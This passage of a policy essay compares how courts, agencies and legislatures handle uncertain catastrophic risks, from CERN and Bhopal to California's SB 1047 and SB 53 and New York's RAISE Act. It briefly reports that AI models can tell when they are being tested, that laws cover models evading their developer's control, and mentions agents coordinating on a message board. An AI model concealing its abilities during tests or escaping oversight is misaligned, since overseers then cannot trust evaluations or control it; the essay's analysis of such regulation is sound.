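- **Did the group's culture discourage doubt?** Investigators of the 2003 *Columbia* space shuttle disaster blamed NASA's culture as much as the piece of foam that damaged the wing. CERN's chief scientist told the *New Yorker* that officials had instructions to say the probability of a disaster was zero, not that it was very small.
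- **Did anyone have something to gain?** The judge should ask who chose the assessors, who employed them, and what a different answer would have cost them.

A court can answer the last two questions well because it can demand internal emails and question employees under oath. Johnson added a fifth question, about fraud and faked results, in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* (2021). In the 2017 chapter *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, he suggested comparing what scientists say about their experiment with what they say elsewhere. For example, a physicist who writes that nobody knows how gravity works at tiny scales should have to explain why he is certain about tiny black holes.

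The evidence is often ambiguous. John Ellis, a CERN theorist, asked an audience of colleagues which of them believed the black holes would be stable, and joked that he was holding a laser. Johnson takes this as a sign that dissent was unwelcome, but it may only have been a joke. Similarly, the safety arguments could have changed because physicists took criticism seriously. Ellis's remark in 2010 that the safety reviews were a "foregone conclusion" is stronger evidence, though he meant that evidence from cosmic rays had already settled the question.

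Johnson's own article shows how easily errors spread, since a judge who relied on it would have repeated its mistake about the Brookhaven reviewers. Johnson writes that they were comfortable with a 1 in 5,000 risk of destroying the Earth, but their limit was 1 in 10,000. The higher figure apparently comes from the doubling mistake that the physicist Adrian Kent later admitted.

### Objections to Johnson's test

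Johnson rejects the objection that judges aren't competent to review science. He argues that courts decide every day whether a risk is reasonable, and that refusing to decide would leave the scientists as judges in their own case. He adds that a generalist judge may even do better than a specialist when nobody can calculate the risk. He cites a 1946 case in which a federal appeals court stopped coal mining that might have caused railroad tracks to sink, and declared that it "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". No court could apply those words literally, since running trains also risks lives. Engineers also understood the danger in that case.

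A more serious objection is that the test doesn't measure how large the risk is. Nearly every ambitious project relies on new theories and on experts who want it to succeed. Johnson says that either side must be able to win, but his preliminary review went badly for CERN even though he thought the odds of a disaster were "quite slim". Since a flawed assessment doesn't make an experiment dangerous, a plaintiff who proved only that the assessment was biased would probably lose after *Winter*. In 2009 Johnson relied on an easier standard, under which a plaintiff only had to raise "serious questions" and show that the balance of hardships tipped sharply in her favor. The Ninth Circuit still allows a version of that standard, but the plaintiff must now also show that irreparable harm is likely.

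The test could also be one-sided. People who warn of disasters have careers, donors and close-knit groups of their own, and a judge should ask them the same questions. It could also discourage openness, because an organization that publishes a long, honest risk assessment gives an opponent much more to attack than one that publishes a paragraph of reassurance. CERN's physicists had already learned to avoid publishing probabilities.

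Arvidsson (2023), in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, a doctoral thesis at City, University of London, answers some of these objections by changing the purpose of the test. Arvidsson turns Johnson's categories into "deficiency factors", which a reviewer uses to judge whether a risk assessment is currently as reliable as it should be. The reviewer, which could be a court or an international agency, doesn't have to estimate a probability or choose between scientific theories, and a finding of deficiency does not automatically lead to a ban. The remedy therefore fits the evidence better, since proof of a bad assessment is a good reason to demand a better one. But someone still has to decide how reliable an assessment should be, and whether the activity must stop while the assessment is redone. A year's delay might be almost as bad as a ban for an AI company racing its competitors.

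Johnson's questions apply well to AI companies, because their own staff write most of their safety assessments. Some facts of the Hugging Face incident are what he would look for, such as the early sighting of the agents' message board that OpenAI's leaders did not understand. California officials can pursue such facts without having to show that AI might cause extinction.

### When the assessment comes from the government

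Judges are much less willing to question a risk assessment by a government agency. In the 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told the boards that license reactors to assume that nuclear waste in permanent storage would release nothing into the environment, though no permanent storage site existed. NRDC, an environmental group, challenged the assumption, and an appeals court agreed.

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", and that a court reviewing such predictions must generally be "at its most deferential". The justices asked whether the commission had considered the uncertainty, disclosed it and explained its choice rationally, without deciding whether the waste would stay contained. They also noted that some of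 the commission's other assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, including one that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape.

Because courts defer to agencies, the source of an estimate matters a great deal. Russell could not repeat other people's probabilities to a jury, but the commission could assume a release of zero because its explanation was rational. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of accepting an agency's reading, but that ruling did not end deference on scientific questions. In 2025 the Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' environmental studies.

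Deference is harder to defend when an agency assesses the risk of its own project. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, points out that US regulators often act against private companies over a one in a million chance of killing a single person. Yet the Energy Department started the Brookhaven collider even though one of the reviewers' models could only put an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth. That limit may be well above the true risk, but regulators' estimates of cancer risk are often deliberately high too. Johnson wants courts to review such projects without deferring to the agency. The law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence offers only money after the harm, and it exempts decisions that involve policy judgment.

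Opponents of the 1997 launch of *Cassini*, a NASA spacecraft that carried 32.8 kilograms of plutonium, said an accident could cause cancer in large numbers of people. A federal judge in Hawaii weighed the official probabilities and the cost of delay, and refused to stop the launch.

Judges' deference to agencies can also help people who warn of a danger. In a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia, the Supreme Court struck down a strict workplace limit because the agency had not first found that the existing risk was significant. The main opinion suggested that a one in a billion chance of death clearly would not be significant, while one in a thousand might well be. It also said that an agency may use cautious assumptions that risk protecting people too much. If Congress passed the Frontier Act and the commerce secretary suspended an AI project as an "imminent catastrophic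 risk", the company would be asking a judge not to defer to the secretary. The secretary could rely on expert estimates that a jury might not be allowed to hear, as long as there was a rational explanation for trusting them.

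## The nuclear freeze and Bhopal: public alarm with and without a law

A regulator can act on an uncertain danger only if a legislature has given it the power, and public alarm does not reliably persuade legislators to grant that power. In the early 1980s, one of the largest protest movements in American history called for a halt to the nuclear arms race. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding resolution, which the Senate rejected. A few years later, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, a much smaller American campaign about toxic chemicals won a law backed by fines.

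### A four-page proposal

In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defense researcher, advised American peace groups to demand that both the United States and the Soviet Union stop building nuclear weapons, instead of the United States alone. She predicted that most Americans would support this, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. In April 1980 she and three peace groups published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She planned to spend several years winning over churches, unions and ordinary voters before taking the idea into elections.

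Physicians and scientists explained what nuclear weapons would do. Physicians for Social Responsibility, which the pediatrician Helen Caldicott had helped revive, gave talks on the consequences of nuclear war, and the Union of Concerned Scientists endorsed the freeze. Maar recounts in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that in April 1982 Roger Molander, who had worked on the National Security Council staff under three presidents, organized a week of speeches, films and vigils in 650 communities.

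The Reagan administration also frightened people unintentionally. Thomas K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said Americans could survive in ditches covered with doors and dirt "if there are enough shovels to go around". In a September 1981 Gallup poll, 70% of Americans said nuclear war was a real possibility, according to *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022).

Late in 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues warned that even a small nuclear war could darken and cool the planet. In a master's thesis, Powell criticizes them for putting publicity ahead of scientific review. The freeze movement had held its largest rally more than a year earlier, so the idea of a nuclear winter can't explain its growth.

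### Ten states vote

Supporters in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980, sooner than Forsberg's plan intended, and won in 59 of 62 towns. Reagan carried 33 of the 62 in the presidential election that day, and 30 of those 33 backed the freeze. On June 12, 1982, between 750,000 and a million people marched to a rally in New York's Central Park. Wisconsin voters approved a freeze that September, and on November 2 so did voters in eight more states and the District of Columbia. Arizona was the only state to reject it. About a third of the American electorate could vote in these referendums. The average vote in November was 60% to 40% in favor, according to *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states* (Jagoda, 1982).

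New Jersey approved the freeze with 66% of the vote and California with only 52.3%, although supporters in California spent about $2 million on advertising. The White House had set up a group to fight the freeze, and Reagan told Californians it would expose the country to "nuclear blackmail". He later claimed that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed the movement.

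The California measure only required the governor to write to the president and other officials, urging them to propose a freeze to the Soviet Union, according to UC Law SF's summary (1982). New Jersey's vote was advisory, whereas some of the 2026 data center measures were bans.

Polls taken in 1983 found an average of 72% in favor of a freeze and 20% against. But about as many people as supported the freeze doubted that the Soviet Union would honor an agreement. This made the support weaker than it looked, because a senator could vote against the freeze and tell constituents that he shared their doubts.

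### What the House passed

Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a resolution for an immediate freeze in March 1982. The Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that the administration had been slow to announce its own arms control proposal, which left an opening for the freeze. Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner offered a rival resolution calling for a freeze only at equal and sharply reduced levels. The administration believed the Soviets were ahead, so under this version the United States could keep building until the two sides agreed on lower numbers.

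On August 5, 1982, the House voted 204 to 202 to replace its freeze resolution with a similar substitute, according to *97th Congress > House > Vote 590* in Voteview, a database of congressional votes. If one supporter had switched sides, the vote would have been a tie and the substitute would have failed.

Democrats gained 26 House seats that November, and on May 4, 1983, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. Opponents had added conditions during 42 hours of debate over six days. Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* summarizes the final text, which said that arms negotiators should pursue "an immediate, mutual, and verifiable freeze" and also decide "when and how" to achieve one. Until the two countries had ratified an agreement, the resolution would not prevent the United States from modernizing and deploying its weapons. Even under a freeze, either side could replace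 old weapons one for one with new ones of the same type. Another amendment would revoke the freeze if arms reductions didn't follow within a "reasonable" time, which the negotiators would set.

Members couldn't agree on whether the resolution would bind the president. *The nuclear freeze resolution* (Mackay) reports that Henry Hyde, the Illinois Republican who led the opposition, compared a partly binding resolution to "a carnivorous vegetarian". Both sides accepted that the resolution was mainly symbolic. Later that month, Congress approved money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Reagan called the resolution "greatly improved" but said he could not responsibly support it (Reagan Library, 1983).

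The Republican Senate never passed the freeze. Kennedy offered it as an amendment to another bill on October 31, 1983, and senators voted 58 to 40 to set it aside. He tried again in October 1984, on a bill to raise the debt limit, and lost by 55 to 42.

### The Day After

On November 20, 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Freeze groups organized viewing parties and prepared their members for interviews. The White House presented the film as an argument for its own policy of deterrence and sent Secretary of State George Shultz to make that case on ABC immediately after the broadcast. Conservatives had predicted panic, but Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*, reports that the hotlines set up for distraught viewers were largely silent.

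William Adams's team interviewed 510 people by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, before it began, and 418 others after it ended. Adams (1984), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, found no change in support for a freeze, in opposition to unilateral disarmament, or in beliefs about how likely or severe a nuclear war would be. The only significant change helped Reagan. Before the broadcast, 47% of people refused to say whether he or Walter Mondale, later his Democratic opponent, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war, and afterward 58% refused.

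With samples of this size, the survey would probably have missed a shift of less than about six points in support for the freeze. The 11-point change is larger, but the survey tested at least seven attitudes, so the change could still be due to chance. In the team's later article, *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) examined messages people sent to Congress, the White House, ABC and antinuclear groups and found no new movement against nuclear weapons.

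Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, reached a different conclusion after surveying the same households two weeks before the film and again afterward. Nuclear war became more salient, and people were more likely to say they would do something to oppose it. But they also felt less able to make a difference, and fewer of them expected or even wanted to survive. Many of these changes appeared in people who hadn't watched the film.

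The two sets of results are compatible. Adams' team took its first measurement after weeks of publicity, so it could detect only the effect of the broadcast itself. The household survey started earlier and captured more of the controversy, but it had no comparison group that the controversy hadn't reached. Other events could also have caused some of the change, such as the Soviet Union's shooting down of a Korean airliner in September and the arrival of American missiles in Europe. People felt less able to do anything, as research on fear appeals would predict for a frightening film without a remedy. The film did little for the freeze in the Senate, where support rose only from 40 votes to 42 in the following year.

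Reagan saw the film at Camp David about a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. But Reagan had already said in April 1982, a year and a half before he saw the film, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". After the broadcast he went ahead with the missiles for Europe, and Overpeck finds that the film had no immediate effect on his foreign policy.

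### Whether the movement changed policy

Reagan made that remark about nuclear war a month after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, which suggests that the movement influenced what he said. Historians disagree about how much it influenced what he did. Wittner credits the freeze campaign and its allies with an important victory, since by the early 1990s the two countries had stopped testing and deploying new weapons and had cut their arsenals. He cites Reagan telling Shultz in late 1983 that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons if "arms control remains an issue". Maar found White House memos that treated the movement as a serious threat, including one that advised adopting the word "freeze" to co-opt it.

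Other historians think Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along. According to the publisher's description of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, many observers consider the activists' influence negligible and give the Reagan administration sole credit for ending the Cold War. Wittner gives the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev a large part in the outcome. That makes it hard to say how much would have happened without American protesters, although Wittner argues that Western activists influenced Gorbachev too.

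Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, takes the most convincing position, which lies between these. He concludes that the movement never got its proposal adopted but forced the administration to start arms talks sooner than it had intended, and that protesters had little influence over the terms once talks began. Knopf took part in the movement, so he has some reason to think it mattered, but his claim is narrow enough to check. The dates fit, since the talks on long-range weapons opened in June 1982, three months after the resolution reached the Senate. His earlier statistical study, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), also found that protest made US governments more likely to seek arms talks during the Cold War.

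The movement may also have encouraged a weapons program. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended the technology to him the previous summer as a "uniquely effective reply" to the freeze. Maar thinks the plan took away much of the movement's momentum.

### Bhopal and the right to know

On the night of December 2, 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. The gas drifted over nearby neighborhoods and killed thousands of people. Indian officials eventually recognized more than 5,000 deaths, and other estimates are much higher.

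Union Carbide made the same chemical at Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985, after the company had spent millions of dollars on safety there, a cloud of another pesticide ingredient escaped and sent more than 100 people to hospitals. Nobody died, but the leak showed Americans that such accidents did not only happen in poor countries.

American unions and environmental groups had been campaigning on toxic chemicals for years. Workers wanted to know the names and effects of the substances they handled, and people living near factories wanted to know what was in the air. Philadelphia passed an ordinance in 1981 that gave both groups a right to this information, and New Jersey passed a state law in 1983. After Bhopal, members of Congress could borrow from existing rules.

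They put the right to know into a bill to renew Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up toxic waste. The taxes that paid for Superfund had expired in September 1985, so Congress had a strong reason to pass a bill. The House version already required companies to tell the public about any emission of about 400 extremely toxic chemicals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The House*. These chemicals could kill quickly, as the gas in Bhopal had.

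Bob Edgar, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and Gerry Sikorski, a Minnesota Democrat, wanted companies to report their routine emissions too, including emissions of chemicals that cause disease over many years. The House adopted their amendment on December 10, 1985, by 212 votes to 211, with 12 members not voting, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1985 Scorecard Vote*. Both chambers later passed the final bill by wide margins, and Reagan signed it on October 17, 1986. The right-to-know provisions became Title III of the *Superfund Amendments and Reauthorization Act of 1986*, also known as the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act.

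### Duties and enforcement

The law requires each state to set up an emergency commission, which appoints local committees to plan for chemical accidents. A plant that holds more than a set amount of an extremely hazardous substance has to notify them and help with the plan. It must report a serious leak immediately and give the local fire department a list of its hazardous chemicals. Larger manufacturers also have to report every year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release into the air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes these figures in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory.

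The EPA could fine a company up to $25,000 for a violation, and in many cases for each day it continued. Someone who knowingly failed to report a dangerous leak could go to prison. States, local governments and private citizens can sue as well, though in 1998 the Supreme Court limited citizens' suits. A Chicago steel company had filed none of its reports for years, but filed them all before an environmental group sued. The justices held that the group lacked standing because fines paid to the Treasury would not remedy any injury to the group.

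The law doesn't limit what a plant may store or emit, so a company can comply fully and still have a disaster. Congress did not tell the EPA to require accident prevention plans from plants until 1990. Recent laws that require AI companies to report incidents have the same limitation.

The first emissions reports covered 1987, and the EPA released them in 1989. The economist James Hamilton found that the publicly traded companies in the reports lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of the release. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases fell by nearly half over the following decade.

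Actual pollution probably fell by less than reported. Companies estimate most of their emissions, and Scott de Marchi and Hamilton found that large reported drops in air pollution did not always match the readings from the EPA's own monitors. The reporting thresholds also exaggerate progress. A plant that uses 11,000 pounds of a solvent a year has to report, but if it cuts its use to 9,000 pounds it no longer has to, and its reported emissions go from thousands of pounds to zero. Lori Bennear estimated that this effect could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Other laws, such as the Clean Air Act, may also explain some of the rest.

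### Why one campaign won a law

| | Nuclear freeze | Right to know |
|---|---|---|
| Who warned | Physicians, arms control researchers, churches | Unions, environmental groups |
| What the public saw | Talk of winnable nuclear war; a fictional attack on television | Thousands of deaths in India; a leak in West Virginia |
| Text before Congress | A resolution on what US negotiators should seek | Reporting duties inside the Superfund bill |
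| Result | House passed it 278–149; Senate set it aside twice | House adopted the key amendment 212–211; became law in 1986 |
| Who could enforce it | Nobody | EPA, states, local governments, citizens |

The number of alarmed people does not explain why a right-to-know law followed Bhopal while the freeze produced no binding law, since the freeze had far more marchers, petitions and ballot victories. These two cases are enough to show that mass support does not guarantee a binding law and that a law does not require a mass movement.

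The Bhopal disaster clearly helped the right-to-know campaign. According to EBSCO's encyclopedia entry on the 1986 law, Congress acted to prevent similar accidents in the United States. The freeze movement could also point to a disaster, since nuclear weapons had killed far more people at Hiroshima and Nagasaki than the gas did at Bhopal, but those bombings were not recent. Bhopal does little to explain the amendment on routine emissions, which passed by one vote, because those emissions had nothing to do with the accident. The disaster made members of Congress willing to consider chemical safety, and campaigners used the opportunity to ask for something they already wanted.

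Another plausible explanation is that the remedy for chemical hazards could work locally. A fire chief who knows what is in a burning warehouse can do his job better, whatever happens in the next town. People voted on the nuclear freeze locally too, but a governor's letter to the president supporting it doesn't make anyone safer unless the American and Soviet governments act on it.

Having a bill ready mattered less. Forsberg's proposal was in print two years before Congress took it up, and the freeze had a text in both chambers from March 1982. The right-to-know campaign could draw on rules that cities and states had already tried, and it had a bill that Congress needed to pass. A must-pass bill isn't enough by itself, though, since Kennedy attached the freeze to a debt-limit bill and still lost.

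The best-supported explanation is that Congress can give orders to an American chemical company but not to the Soviet Union. Some of the evidence comes from the antinuclear movement, whose activists did better when they asked Congress to withhold money, which it can do without Soviet agreement. Cortright credits a parallel campaign with helping to cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50, and freeze groups with helping to persuade Congress to stop funding nuclear tests. Other factors may also explain both successes. The MX had local opponents in Utah and Nevada, where the Air Force wanted to put it, and Congress cut off test funding in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

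The cases differ in other ways too. The president fought the freeze as a threat to his defense program, but he signed the Superfund bill. The freeze would have stopped a major government program, while the right-to-know law only required companies to file forms. There are more differences than cases, so nobody can tell which difference was decisive, and someone who chose two other campaigns from the same decade might reach another conclusion.

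A third case shows that a foreign rival is an obstacle that can be overcome. In the 1950s, protesters in the United States and abroad objected to radioactive fallout from nuclear tests. Knopf finds that they pushed the Eisenhower administration to give a halt to testing top priority in arms talks, although Eisenhower had preferred other ideas. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The protesters were objecting to a harm that scientists could already measure in milk and children's teeth, and Eisenhower, unlike Reagan at first, was open to arms control. The treaty still permitted underground tests, which both superpowers continued for more than 25 years.

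## How warnings about AI became statutes, vetoes and pledges

The Environmental Protection Agency could fine a factory that ignored the 1986 right-to-know law, but nobody could have punished a negotiator for ignoring the nuclear freeze resolution. Warnings about AI have led to texts of both kinds since 2024. A text that can bind someone has five features:

1. It names who must act.
2. It sets a threshold, so that companies can tell whether it covers them.
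3. It imposes a duty that an outsider can check.
4. It gives someone the power to enforce that duty.
5. It attaches a penalty to a breach.

A speed limit has all five. Drivers have to stay under 55 miles an hour, the police check with a radar gun, and a speeding driver pays a fine. A limit of 200 miles an hour would also have all five, so an enforceable rule is not necessarily useful.

### SB 1047

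In August 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. It applied to developers that trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about twelve days to do that much work.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) turned the fear of an AI catastrophe into a legal term, "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if a person doing the same thing would be committing a crime, as well as other harms of comparable severity. The bill did not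 specify how many deaths counted as "mass casualties".

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to tell whether staff were following it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and it could not have released or used the model if the risk was "unreasonable". From 2026 it would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. It would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Cloud companies that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model would have had to identify the customer and be able to cut the customer off.

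The attorney general could sue to stop a violation. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model whose training computation cost $100 million, those limits were $10 million and $30 million, and they would have risen with training costs.

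SB 1047 therefore had all five features, but some of its duties were much easier to check than others. Anyone can find out whether a company has hired an auditor. A judge deciding whether a risk of mass casualties was unreasonable would have had to weigh the kind of probability that Judge Gonzalez Rogers kept from the jury in Musk's case. The ban on dangerous releases dealt with the catastrophe most directly, but it would have been the hardest part for the state to enforce before anything went wrong.

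### The letters and the veto

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in August 2024 that the bill was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They pointed out that it required no license and let companies assess their own risks. The next month, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting it.

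Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that the bill would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models, and that the shutdown requirement would discourage companies from giving models away. Her second objection was weak because the final text required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. Her first was stronger because developers still had to take reasonable care to prevent harm from versions that other people had modified. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose, made the distraction argument, complaining that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected present ones such as deepfakes.

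Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size and cost. He warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the public might get "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, so strict standards would apply even to a large model doing something trivial. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

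Newsom vetoed the bill but wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and that California might well need to act alone if Congress didn't. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. The prospect of losing some of them probably played a part in his decision. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had co-sponsored the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a California State Senate press release.

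### What the governor's experts said about evidence

Newsom asked Li and two other academic leaders, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to recommend an approach. Their group published its final report in June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill, but it rejected the idea that a government should wait for victims before it regulates. It argued that evidence includes simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, and comparisons with earlier industries. People can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm, for example, without seeing one explode.

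The nuclear comparison is limited because physicists could predict the explosion from a well-tested theory of chain reactions, and nothing comparable exists for AI. Bommasani and colleagues concede that the science of testing AI is immature and that expert estimates of when the same danger could arise range from months to decades from now.

They call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international report led by Bengio. A government that acts early on thin evidence may impose useless rules, and one that waits may find that AI's abilities have jumped and it is too late. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as compulsory disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reports. They cite tobacco companies that suppressed independent research and oil companies whose own documents described the risks of climate change.

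The group also listed what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Models could often tell when they were being tested, so tests might understate the danger. Much of this evidence came from the companies' own publications, which supports the case for disclosure but also means that the state relied heavily on what the companies chose to publish.

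Bommasani and colleagues recommend that officials focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. This test makes sense for biological weapons, since instructions for making them may already be online, but it doesn't help officials assess the risk of an AI escaping its developer's control, because older tools don't pose that risk.

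### SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will play a substantial part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

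The law counts an event that kills 51 people as a catastrophe. That is fewer deaths than in many airliner crashes and far fewer than in most experts' warnings. The law sets no minimum probability for the event. Its drafters avoided the argument over whether the chance is 1% or 25% by requiring companies to describe how they assess the risk.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million:

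- **Disclosure.** A large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous abilities, decides on releases, uses outside evaluators and protects its models from theft. With each new model, the company also has to publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its own internal use.
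- **Incident reports.** Any developer above the computing threshold has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- **Whistleblowers.** A developer may not punish an employee for reporting a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

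The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller developers that train a model above the threshold must also report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, along with its shutdown requirement, annual audits, safety duties before training, rules for cloud companies, oversight board, and fines that rose with the cost of training. It also extended the deadline for ordinary incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days. SB 1047 would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on safety, but SB 53's whistleblower rules cover only employees whose job includes dealing with critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

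The legislature used the expert report selectively. Bommasani and colleagues named three key instruments for making AI companies more transparent: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public disclosure. The findings at the start of SB 53 repeat that sentence almost word for word but leave out third-party evaluations.

The legislature kept the computing threshold, the feature Newsom had criticized most, though it conceded in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future. Bommasani and colleagues had called such thresholds imperfect but often necessary, which may have changed Newsom's mind. It is at least as likely that he objected less because crossing the threshold now required a company to publish documents instead of exposing it to a ban.

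SB 53 lets California penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework, which makes the company's promises enforceable but also gives it a reason to promise less. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of the law codifies what the major companies already claim to do, which holds less careful rivals to the same rules.

Newsom has since restored a little of what SB 1047 contained. LaCasse reports that he signed two more bills in 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new models, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. The deadline is January 2028 for SB 813 and January 2029 for AB 1405. Neither law includes a shutdown requirement.

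### New York follows the same path

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, but only after legislators agreed to change it. She complained that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

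New York's amended RAISE Act copies the definition of catastrophic risk and the computing and revenue thresholds in California's SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In both states, legislators passed a bill that would have kept some models off the market, but the governor eventually accepted a law that requires companies to publish and report information.

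New York's version is stricter in some ways. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay for its work, or face a fine of $1,000 a day. The office may also write rules that require further reports without going back to the legislature.

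New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state has opened its registration portal (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17 (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same day and adds the independent audits that California dropped.

### The EU's computing threshold

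The European Union's 2024 AI Act starts from the idea of "systemic risk". This is roughly a danger that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, could spread widely, and could seriously harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The preamble mentions help with making weapons, failures of human control, and models that copy themselves.

Nobody can measure a model's systemic risk before the model exists, so the law uses the amount of computation in training as a substitute. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold,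 which partly addresses Newsom's worry about small but dangerous models. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has a provision that does this.

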